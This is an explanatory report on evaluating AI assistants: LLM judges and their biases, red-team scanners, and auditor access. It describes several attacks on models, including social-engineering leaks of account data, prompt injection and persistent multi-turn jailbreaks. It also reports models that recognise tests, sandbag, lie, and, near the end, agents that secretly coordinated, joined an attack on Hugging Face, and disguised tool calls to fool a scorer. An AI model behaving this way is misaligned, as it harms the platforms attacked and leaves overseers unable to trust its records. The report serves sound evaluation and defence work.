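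A rubric is a written set of criteria, such as "tells the account holder that the old card will stop working" or "does not ask for the full card number". The bank can also supply a reference answer, which helps when grading depends on facts the judge doesn't otherwise have, such as the bank's fees. Inspect's standard judge receives the question, the reply and a criterion, which can contain a rubric or a reference answer, and must end its response with a grade in a set format. AISI's *Model Grading* describes precautions against replies that could influence their own grade, for example by containing a line that looks like a passing grade.

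In a pairwise comparison, the judge compares two replies to the same message and picks the better one. This works well for qualities that are hard to put into a rubric, such as tact. But it produces only a ranking, and the better reply may still be one the bank would never want to send.

Yes-or-no criteria tend to work better than ratings. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), which studied how models refuse requests from people in distress, judges agreed with people more closely on yes-or-no criteria than on ratings from 1 to 5. On one of the rated criteria, a judge scored 50 replies an average of 0.56 points higher than one human rater and 0.94 points higher than another. Part of the difference in agreement comes from the statistic, which counts scores of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as scores of 1 and 5. Still, a gap of half a point or more between judge and human on a five-point scale could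 easily hide a difference between two models.

The bank also has to choose the judge. If the user doesn't name one, Inspect has the model under test grade its own answers. In the comparison above, A would grade A and B would grade B, so A's 4-point lead might only mean that A grades more leniently. Inspect has a setting that stops the run with an error if nobody has named a judge. Borderline grades can also change from one run to the next because the judge's output is partly random. AISI suggests setting the judge's temperature to zero where the vendor allows it, though it doesn't suggest this for the model under test.

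### Do judges agree with people?

To check how well a judge grades, the bank needs replies that people have also graded. It might ask two employees to grade the same 200 replies separately and settle their disagreements, then compare the agreed grades with the judge's.

The obvious measure, how often the judge and the people agree, can be badly misleading when most replies are fine. Two judges who each call 92% of replies safe at random will agree about 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08²). Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

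*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reported that a judge from Google's Gemma family gave the same safety label as other judges in 84.6% of cases in one category of misuse, yet its kappa was 0.02. In another category, its kappa was 0.64. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a judge with human annotators on 100 mental-health conversations and reported agreement of 78% to 87%, but a kappa of only 0.33 to 0.39.

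Judges can do considerably better. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis. Kappa against the human consensus was 0.56 for Kimi, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.75 for Gemini. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone, but it would have helped a bank that didn't know which judge was best. Agreement on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. The judges were almost perfect at detecting when a reply failed to refer the user to help, but poor at detecting when it embellished a delusion. The bank should check each criterion separately, because the overall figure of 0.74 doesn't show that weakness.

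Disagreement between judges is less of a problem for comparisons than for absolute rates. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests assistants that search documents, kappa between pairs of automated safety judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, but the judges' averages over many replies showed broadly the same trends. The bank might therefore trust such a judge's finding that a new version of the assistant is much safer than the old one, but not its finding that the new version gives a harmful reply 2% of the time.

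### Answer order and family preference

In pairwise comparisons, judges often favour a reply because of where it appears. Researchers test for this by showing the judge the same two replies in both orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges this way on 1,200 pairs each. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the best judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and in 53% for the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

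*LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares replies that contain advertising, found an average error of 31.4% across eight judges after the order of the replies was swapped. The lowest error for any judge was 24.4%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped 1,120 pairs and got inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% from the much older Llama 3 8B. Some reversals are harmless, since two replies can be equally good, but a judge without position bias would reverse its verdicts in both directions about equally often.

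*BayesJudge* (2026) shows that some judges change their verdict when the order of the answers changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second, and in only one did it choose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no position bias on the same material. Since the direction and size of the bias depend on the judge, the bank can't apply a standard correction. It can ask for a verdict in both orders and count a win only when the two agree, which doubles the cost.

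Position can also matter in a rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges favour certain positions in a list of five possible scores. Varying the order of the scores and averaging the results improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The other four were inconclusive, and the gains were mostly for judges that already had a strong bias.

A judge's preference for its own family of models is harder to measure, because if a Gemini judge prefers Gemini's replies, those replies may simply be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) addresses this problem by having judges from several families score the same replies, so that family preference appears as a difference from the other judges' scores.

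*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the win rates that judges gave their own model family with those given by other judges. A Gemma judge gave its own family a win rate 3.8 points higher than the other judges did, and a Llama judge gave its own family one 2.6 points higher, but a Qwen judge gave its own family one 2.8 points lower. *CAREBench* (2026) analysed 7,489 decisions on child-safety risks and found that judges were modestly less likely to call a reply unacceptable when it came from their own family, after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how well each model behaved.

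Earlier results vary just as much. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, that Llama 3 8B was harsher on its own, and that Llama and Mistral judges showed no preference for models from their own families. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings with other judges' ratings of the same answers and found differences from −38% to +90% on one benchmark. The studies use different measures and mostly older judges, so they don't support a general estimate, but they show that the effect can be as large as the gaps people care about. A 3.8-point preference would account for nearly all of A's lead over B. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from neither model's family, which is awkward if the bank's evaluation tool comes from its model vendor and offers only that vendor's judges.

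### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even an unbiased judge makes mistakes, and they don't cancel out. Suppose a judge flags 60 of the assistant's 1,000 replies as harmful. From replies that people have graded, the bank knows that the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones. At those rates, about 39 of the 60 flagged replies are harmless and the judge misses about 2 harmful ones, so the share of harmful replies is about 2.3% rather than 6%.

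If h is the true share, the judge flags 0.90 × h correctly and 0.04 × (1 − h) by mistake, and the two have to add up to 0.06. Solving for h gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If a judge flags 6% of all replies, catches 90% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones, the estimated share of harmful replies is (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or about 2.3%. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies instead of 4%, the estimate falls by about half, to 0.01/0.85, or about 1.2%.

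| Out of 1,000 replies | If the judge wrongly flags 4% | If it wrongly flags 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 23 | 12 |
| Harmful replies that the judge flags | 21 | 11 |
| Harmless replies that the judge flags | 39 | 49 |
| Total flagged | 60 | 60 |

The formula dates from 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is when the screening test is imperfect. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to model judges and added a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about both the judge and the replies. They simulated 10,000 tests for each of 21 true scores. An interval that ignored the judge's mistakes almost never contained the true score, except at a few of the 21 values. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

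The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's two error rates. Suppose the 4% false-alarm rate comes from 200 harmless replies, eight of which the judge wrongly flagged. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 7.7%. At 2%, the formula gives a harmful share of 4.5%. At 7.7%, the result is negative, which means that false alarms alone could explain all 60 flags. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, people would have to label about 5,900 harmless replies, which is more work than the bank would need to grade all 1,000 replies by hand.

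*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether 65,704 pairs of scientific review comments made a similar point. On 164 pairs labelled by people, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts. Three mistakes are not much to base a false-alarm rate on, but the researchers included that uncertainty in their final intervals.

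The error rates must also apply to the replies being scored. If people labelled obvious leaks but the assistant's real leaks are subtle, the judge will catch fewer than 90% of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one set of labels to correct scores for several models assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on all of them. Family preference breaks that assumption. If the judge wrongly flags 4% of A's harmless replies and 5% of B's, and flags 60 replies from each, the raw scores are identical even though A is about twice as likely to give a harmful reply.

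### Rare failures

The correction matters most when failures are rare. If the judge had flagged 400 replies instead of 60, the corrected share would be 41.9% with a false-alarm rate of 4% and 41.2% with a rate of 5%, a negligible difference. With 60 flags, most are false alarms, so a small change in the false-alarm rate greatly changes the corrected share. For a leak that happens once in 10,000 conversations, even a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would produce about ten false alarms for every real leak.

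People can remove false alarms by reading the flagged replies. In the example, reading all 60 would take about two hours at two minutes each. If they find that 21 are harmful and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies, the estimate is 21/0.90, or about 23 in 1,000. This estimate doesn't depend on the false-alarm rate, and its standard error is about half a percentage point if the 90% figure is right. Grading 200 randomly chosen replies by hand would take more than three times as long and give a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

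Missed failures are harder to deal with because nobody has a list of them to read. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge monitoring agents that handled real transactions caught only about one in five known defect patterns. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations that contained defects, so a failure rate of zero from such a judge is not evidence that an assistant is safe.

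The bank needs examples of real failures to estimate how many its judge misses, and a well-behaved assistant produces very few. People can look for some in a random sample of the replies that the judge passed, but if 2 in 940 of those are harmful, a sample of 100 will probably contain none. Red teaming can supply more, though attacks designed to cause a leak may produce failures that are more blatant than those in ordinary conversations. The bank can check for some failures without the judge. For example, a short program can search for account numbers that don't belong to the person asking, and it will apply the same rule to every reply.

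## Scanning a model for safety failures

Red teaming by hand is slow, so the bank would probably start with a scanner, a program that sends hostile messages to a model or application and reports which ones worked. Several scanners are free. Their reports are easy to produce but hard to interpret, because two scanners can give very different figures for the same model, and a scanner can report no failures when some exist.

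### How a scanner works

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, examined four scanners and found that all share the same basic design. A scanner starts with a list of harms, such as giving one account holder's data to someone else. For each harm, a generator takes test messages from a stored list or has a language model write them. The scanner sends the messages to the target, either a bare model or a complete application, and a scorer marks whether each reply is a failure. The scanner then reports the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that worked, usually with examples.

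Scanners differ most in what they do after a refusal. Suppose a scanner, posing as a worried relative, asks the bank's assistant for an account holder's address. The assistant refuses, but says it can help relatives who have legal authority over the account. A scanner with a fixed list of messages sends the next one on the list. An adaptive scanner passes the refusal to an attacking model, which can claim that authority in its next message. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes such a loop, which continues until an attack works or the scanner reaches its limit on attempts.

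| Tool | Fixed parts | Parts that adapt | Maintained by |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Mostly stored prompts, and scorers that mostly follow set rules | A feature that generates new attacks from earlier results | NVIDIA and outside contributors |
| PyRIT | Sets of prompts, templates and standard scenarios | An attacking model that changes tactics during a conversation | Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside contributors |
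| Promptfoo | A list of harms and a list of ways to deliver attacks | Prompts written for the application, and some attacks that react to replies | OpenAI, its owner |
| Petri | Starting scenarios and scoring criteria | A model that improvises the rest of each scenario | Meridian Labs |

Garak is the closest of the four to a checklist. *garak* (2024), the paper that introduced it, compares it to Nmap, which explores a computer network by sending out data and analysing the responses. According to NVIDIA, garak by default runs every active test and scores each one with the methods recommended for that test. Its stored prompts make it easy to compare two versions of an assistant, but they are public, so a vendor can train its model to refuse them.

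PyRIT is more of a toolkit. Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes a command-line scanner, a browser interface for human testers and a library for programmers to build their own attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026) reported that PyRIT had no official library of attack patterns, so users had to assemble their own. Microsoft now advertises standard scenarios for harmful content, data leakage and other risks, which should make PyRIT easier to start using.

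Promptfoo is probably the easiest for the bank to use, because it generates attacks from a description of the application. Its list of harms has a financial section, with tests of whether the model makes up market data or agrees with risky investment plans. However, Promptfoo's cloud service generates the attacks, and follow-up attacks draw on earlier attempts. The bank should find out what the tool sends to that service before using confidential material in a test.

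The other three tools mostly test whether a hostile user can get a harmful reply, while Petri also looks for bad behaviour that nobody requested, such as lying to a user or taking drastic action without permission. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each model through 181 scenarios with each of two auditor models, and three judges scored all 362 transcripts. Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many of the scenarios could provoke the behaviour. A score of 0.05 for deception therefore doesn't mean the model deceives 5% of its users.

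### Why scanners disagree

In 2024, Brokman and colleagues ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval on the same four models. For attacks meant to make GPT-4o ignore its restrictions, garak reported a success rate of 55%, CyberSecEval 49%, PyRIT 9% and Giskard 8%. The tools used different prompts and scorers, so the figures didn't show how safe GPT-4o was. The scorers also made many mistakes. Garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks was as high as 37%, and one Giskard scorer treated any reply containing the word "unethical" as safe, even one offering to produce unethical content. All four tools have changed a great deal since.

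A newer comparison, Brenninkmeijer's *Three Red-Teaming Frameworks, One Judge Panel, 5,624 Attacks*, ran Promptfoo, DeepTeam and Evaluatorq against the same targets. These were built on GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Medium. One target was an agent with almost no defences, and another had instructions on what to refuse. A panel of three outside models scored the replies.

| Scanner | Attacks that worked on the weak agent | Attacks that worked on the hardened agent |
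|---|---|---|
| Evaluatorq | 47.3% | 14.9% |
| Promptfoo | 28.7% | 8.4% |
| DeepTeam | 22.0% | 4.6% |

Brenninkmeijer works for Orq, which makes Evaluatorq, and acknowledges in the post that this is a possible source of bias. The ranking of the other two scanners also depends on which attacks the tester selects. In a run that covered each category of harm, Promptfoo's attacks succeeded 16.0% of the time and DeepTeam's 8.0%. When each used only its five strongest methods, Promptfoo dropped to 13.9% and DeepTeam rose to 15.8%. DeepTeam might have done better still if a content filter on the model writing its attacks had not blocked many of them.

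Scoring is the bigger problem. On identical attacks, the scanners' own judges counted from 14% fewer to 147% more failures than the panel did. DeepTeam ranked first when its own judge counted the failures, but last when the panel did. A customer who picks the scanner that reports the most failures might just be picking the one with the strictest judge.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured this effect within a single scanner. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories on three models and scored the same replies twice, once with garak's default scorers and once with a model judge. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the categories, and on more than half in six. Another model then checked the replies in those 22 categories. It agreed with the default scorers 72% of the time and with the model judge 89% of the time. Using a language model as the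 reference may bias the results toward the model judge, but this one agreed with a person on 93% of 200 replies.

Some of garak's default scorers fall far below the 72% figure. They were right about 21% of the time in the category for writing malware, and only 2% of the time in one on misleading claims. They were more accurate than the judge in four of the 22 categories, though. Cost is a weak reason to keep the inaccurate ones, since replacing all the default scorers would add about $5 to a scan that cost about $15.

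The choice of scorer can change which model looks safer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight scorers to the same 1,040 replies from two old Llama models. A human annotator found that attacks succeeded in 4.2% of Llama 2's replies and 5.0% of Llama 3's, which is no real difference. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% according to one widely used classifier, but 3.5% and 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation tool. The moderation tool flagged 34 of Llama 3's replies that the annotator considered harmless, and 32 of those appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

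Some disagreements are about what counts as harm. If a model responds to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, it has done what the user asked, but the story is unlikely to fool anyone. Wan and colleagues recommend stating whether a failure means complying with the request or producing something that could do damage. For the bank, a reply that invents a balance for a stranger's account is a quality problem, while a reply with the real balance is a leak, and a scorer can't distinguish the two from the text alone.

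Replies that the scorer cannot grade are another source of error. Inspect leaves them out of the score, but *Agentic Security* (2026) found that PyRIT recorded them as failed attacks. If 10 of 500 attempts succeed and 90 end in errors or blocked responses, counting those 90 as failures gives a success rate of 2%, but the true rate could be as high as 20%.

Scanners also count attempts differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that reported a 89% success rate for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack got 392 replies to each request and counted as successful if any one of them succeeded, while the older attack got only one reply. An adaptive scanner that stops at its first success has the same advantage over one that scores every message separately.

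### What a clean scan shows

Suppose the scanner attacks the bank's assistant 300 times and no attack succeeds. If each attack independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A true success rate much above 1% would make the result quite unlikely, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1%. When no attack succeeds, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

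That still allows many failures. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Attempts without a failure | 95% upper limit per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The true rate could be far below the limit, or even zero. It could also be higher than these figures, which hold only if the scorer catches every failure. If the scorer catches only one in five, the limit after 300 clean attempts is about 5%.

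The attempts also have to be independent. As with rephrased test questions, ten wordings of the same attack may provide little more information than one. If the 300 attempts came from only 30 ideas, the upper limit could be as high as 10%.

Real attackers violate the assumption more seriously, because they learn. Suppose an attacker's first message has a 1% chance of working, and the attacker learns enough from each refusal to raise the next message's chance by one percentage point. The chance that at least one of the first ten messages works is then 43%, compared with 10% if every message had a 1% chance. The attacker can then post the successful method online, where other people can use it without repeating the failed attempts. A scan with a fixed list doesn't measure how attackers learn from refusals or share what works.

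An attacker can benefit from repeating a request even without learning anything from earlier attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 without disguising them. They tried each request 50 times, using a setting that made replies very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% for a single try at the same requests. Newer models may be much more consistent than Llama 2, but a scan that tries each request once cannot show whether they are.

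Conversations are a better test of persistence. In Brenninkmeijer's comparison, attacks that took several messages worked 28% of the time on average, while one-message attacks that disguised the request with codes stayed below 13%. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, tested 15 models both ways and concluded that the usual one-message benchmarks understate the risk from users who keep trying. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat their safeguards reliably, rather than by success rate.

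A model can also pass a test because it missed the chance to misbehave. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, some models took fewer drastic actions on their own. Anthropic read the transcripts and found a likely reason. The opportunities for such actions now came later, among ordinary material, and some models overlooked them. Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested.

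### Testing the model and testing the assistant

A vendor's scan of a bare model gives a bank little evidence about whether its own assistant will leak account records. The bare model has no such records, so it cannot leak any. If a scanner prompts it for a stranger's balance, it will refuse or invent a number, whereas the assistant can look up the real one.

Suppose the assistant's lookup tool accepts any account number, so a user logged in to their own account can ask about a different number and get someone else's balance. The model may have behaved reasonably, since the request looked routine and the tool allowed it. A scan of the model alone would not find this fault, and switching to a safer model might not fix it. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* describes tests for such cases, which check whether an agent follows the access rules and whether a user can trick it into reading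 or changing records it should not touch.

The bank has to test for prompt injection too, for example in letters people upload. The application can also be safer than the model. A bare model might write a convincing scam email, while the bank's assistant refuses everything unrelated to banking. In Brenninkmeijer's tests, better instructions alone cut the success of attacks by 68% to 79%. But on GPT-5 Mini, the improved instructions were easier for attackers to extract.

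The bank should therefore scan a full copy of the assistant, with its real instructions and access rules but invented account holders. PyRIT can send attacks through a web page or the application's own interface. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that PyRIT doesn't itself run an agent's tools or enforce its permissions, so the bank still has to check the mock database for changes. Brenninkmeijer's test agents had no working tools, so those results cover only what the agents wrote.

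### From a report to a fix

If the scan of the assistant reports 40 failures, somebody has to work out which are real, and this can take longer than the scan. Security scanners for ordinary websites also raise many false alarms, and *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) calls sorting them by hand the most costly stage of the work. A second judge can reduce the number of false alarms. In a hypothetical scan modelled in *Agentic Security*, the first scorer flags 330 of 1,000 attempts, only 45 of them correctly, and a second judge removes 256 of the 285 false alarms.

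If a scan reports 40 failures, a person can read them all. garak's web report doesn't show individual failures, according to *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025), but garak saves the replies in a file. Some "failures" will be refusals that the scorer misclassified. Others will be good answers to harmless questions, because lists of harmful prompts sometimes include harmless ones. One list that Chouldechova and colleagues examined included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

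The next step is to try to reproduce each remaining failure repeatedly, each time in a new conversation with the same settings. If an attack works 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that it won't work in any of ten repeats, but only a 4% chance that it won't work in any of 30. An attack that never works again may still have caused a real leak the first time, so the bank should keep the original trace and check what data the assistant retrieved.

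The bank then has to grade the severity of each failure. Promptfoo's reports include a rating, but the bank knows more about the consequences for its business and customers. Praising a competitor's savings account is embarrassing, while revealing one stranger's balance is a privacy breach. A method for revealing the balance of any account is an emergency, even if it takes an expert 20 messages to find. Grouping failures by cause also helps, because 25 of the 40 may come from the same unguarded lookup tool.

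That tool needs to check that the account belongs to the logged-in user. The bank could instead tell the assistant never to discuss other people's accounts, but attacks still worked 5% to 15% of the time on Brenninkmeijer's hardened agents. An access check in the tool's code works no matter what the attacker persuades the model to say.

After the fix, the bank should rerun the original attacks and then try new ones written by someone who hasn't seen the fix. If the engineers only blocked the phrase "worried relative", the old attacks will fail, but a message from a "concerned neighbour" may still work. The bank also needs to rerun its legitimate requests, in case the model now wrongly refuses them.

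## Getting enough access to the vendor's model

The bank can repair its lookup tool because it controls the application. It can't see inside the vendor's model, but it can detect a leak from the assistant's replies and tool calls. Replies alone may not reveal other faults, such as a model hiding what it can do or behaving well only because it has recognised a test. Evaluators studying these faults need material that only the vendor has, and the vendor usually decides how much of it they get.

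### What each level of access can reveal

With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read replies, as a customer does. White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect the model's internal workings, mainly its activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. Evaluators may also ask for things outside the finished model, such as training records and interviews with staff.

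| What the vendor provides | What an evaluator may find with it |
|---|---|
| Queries to the released model | Wrong answers, harmful replies and attacks that work |
| A version with fewer safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| The raw chain of thought, the model's written reasoning | Plans to deceive, or a suspicion that it is in a test |
| Word probabilities and activations | Signs of lying that the text does not show |
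| Checkpoints, which are saved versions from earlier in training | Misbehaviour that later training removed or hid |
| Training data and records of decisions | What rewarded the misbehaviour, and how the vendor reacted to it |
| Conversations with staff | Gaps in the safeguards that the evaluator did not think to ask about |

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company's outside testers got a release-ready model by default. Testers in cybersecurity and biology also got versions with fewer safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model has the dangerous knowledge. Several organisations could read the raw chain of thought, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

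Access can also be too short to be of much use, because an evaluator who finds something odd on the last day has no time to design a new test. For its September 3, 2026 assessment of GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research had a near-final version of the model for three days and could read its chain of thought on two of them.

Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) already argued that evaluators should look inside a model to learn why it behaves as it does. Evaluation awareness has made this argument more pressing, because a model that can deceive people and tell when it is being tested could look harmless in a test and act differently after release. Apollo Research (2026) therefore wants outside evaluators to have white-box access, which might show that a model has recognised a test even when the model doesn't write that it has.

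### Why vendors limit access

Vendors worry a great deal about trade secrets. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) separates secrets that are valuable only in bulk from secrets that fit into a few sentences. A rival would need many raw chains of thought to train a copy of a model, so a vendor can protect them by keeping the evaluator's work on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves. But a new training method may take only a minute to explain, and the evaluator can't forget it afterwards, so vendors mostly rely on non-disclosure agreements for secrets of that kind.

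Training data and logs can also contain personal information, and every outsider with deep access gives attackers another account to steal. Even ordinary access carries some risk. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that people can use queries alone to work out details of a model's design, recover some of its training data, copy its abilities into another model and get past its safeguards.

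Evaluators also have secrets to protect. If they run a private test on the vendor's machines, the vendor could read the questions and train the next model on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside evaluation has to protect the privacy of both sides.

Apollo proposes several compromises. A vendor could share only the training data from between two checkpoints that behave very differently, or give access to an old training run whose secrets have lost most of their value. It could also run a model judge over its training data, using the evaluator's instructions, and return only the scores. This last arrangement exposes very little, but the evaluator has to trust that the vendor ran the judge on the right data.

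### An experiment with three kinds of audit

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access an auditor needs, and whether more queries or more computing power could replace it. They trained small neural networks as auditors and gave each one a different combination of three resources: access to the model, number of queries, and computing power, measured by the size of the auditor's network. The lowest level of access was the model's output alone. Each higher level added one more hidden layer (a stage of the model's computation), working back from the output towards the input. The researchers ran every combination 64 times.

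**Estimating a fairness gap.** Suppose a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 50% from another. Its fairness gap is the difference between the two approval rates, 0.10. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps, and the auditor had to estimate the gap of a classifier it had not seen.

More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's network was fairly large, and a larger network cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap between the groups' approval rates is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs mainly needs enough of them. When approval rates are near 50%, a gap estimated by simple counting has a standard error of 10 percentage points with 50 applicants from each group, and about 2 points with 1,000 from each.

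**Detecting a swapped response.** A dishonest developer can answer an auditor's query about one applicant with the model's response to a different one. The researchers simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, the developer picked the most similar applicant who would get the opposite decision with about the same confidence, so the false response looked plausible.

Each auditor's score was its AUROC, the chance that it would rate a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Auditors given only the yes-or-no decision scored about 0.50, no matter how many queries or how large a network they had. To do better, they would have had to learn the whole model well enough to predict its decisions.

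The model's raw score for each decision added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input, which still carries information about which applicant the model actually processed, added another 0.05. With all of these, the average was only about 0.69, although this figure includes auditors with very few queries. Additional queries helped little after about 100 per model, and a larger network rarely helped.

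**Detecting lies.** The researchers tested four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and the model's instructions told it either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The auditor saw the question and reply, but not the instructions.

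The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to AUROC on average, and each additional earlier layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score was 0.98. The layer nearest the output seems to contain nearly all the information the auditor can use to recognise this kind of lie, so access to earlier layers adds little.

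| | Fairness gap | Swapped responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | From 100 to 3,000 for each language model |
| Size of the auditor's network, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Effect of more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | The first hidden layer adds 0.13, and each later one 0.01 or less |
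| Effect of more queries | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger networks | Helps up to about 100 | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |
| Effect of a larger network | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Rarely helps | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

The averages hide large differences between language models. Auditors reached 0.91 on Gemma from the text alone, but only 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral, so a rule that gave auditors just enough access to one model could give them too little access to another.

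The lie detectors also generalised poorly. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. On one of those, where a model under pressure changes its usual answer, detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made detectors with hidden-layer access slightly worse on unfamiliar lies. The detectors may have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive instead of the deception, and there is no such instruction when a model lies for its own reasons.

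### How far the experiment carries over

The results suggest that vendors and auditors have room to bargain. A vendor that won't reveal its model's internals could offer a fairness auditor more free queries instead. An auditor looking for lies could ask for one hidden layer and might lose little without the rest.

However, two of the three tasks used classifiers with only five inputs, which are much simpler than a model that runs software for hours. Training the auditors also required knowing the true fairness gaps and which replies were lies, information a real auditor rarely has. The charts show the best of the 64 runs for each combination, chosen on the test data, so they somewhat overstate how well the auditors perform. A cleverer method might also achieve more with the same access.

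The dishonest developer in the second task was also fairly crude. It swapped the applicant but accurately reported the hidden layers for the substitute. A developer that also faked the hidden layers would be harder to catch, but it would have to keep far more numbers consistent.

The highest level of access in the experiment was to the model's hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues didn't test what an auditor gains from weights, training data, internal documents or conversations with staff. They also didn't test logs of what a model did in use, which were the main evidence when outsiders investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026.

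### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to leave each other messages through a shared service for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

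The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce correct flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised tool calls so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. The disguises were all small, but they mean that a trace isn't always a reliable record of what an agent did.

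Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, investigated. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and answered seven questions agreed in advance, including how the agents collaborated and why they joined the attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, far more than three people could read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though these agents were often unreliable. METR accepted about $400,000 in free model use for the work, but no payment.

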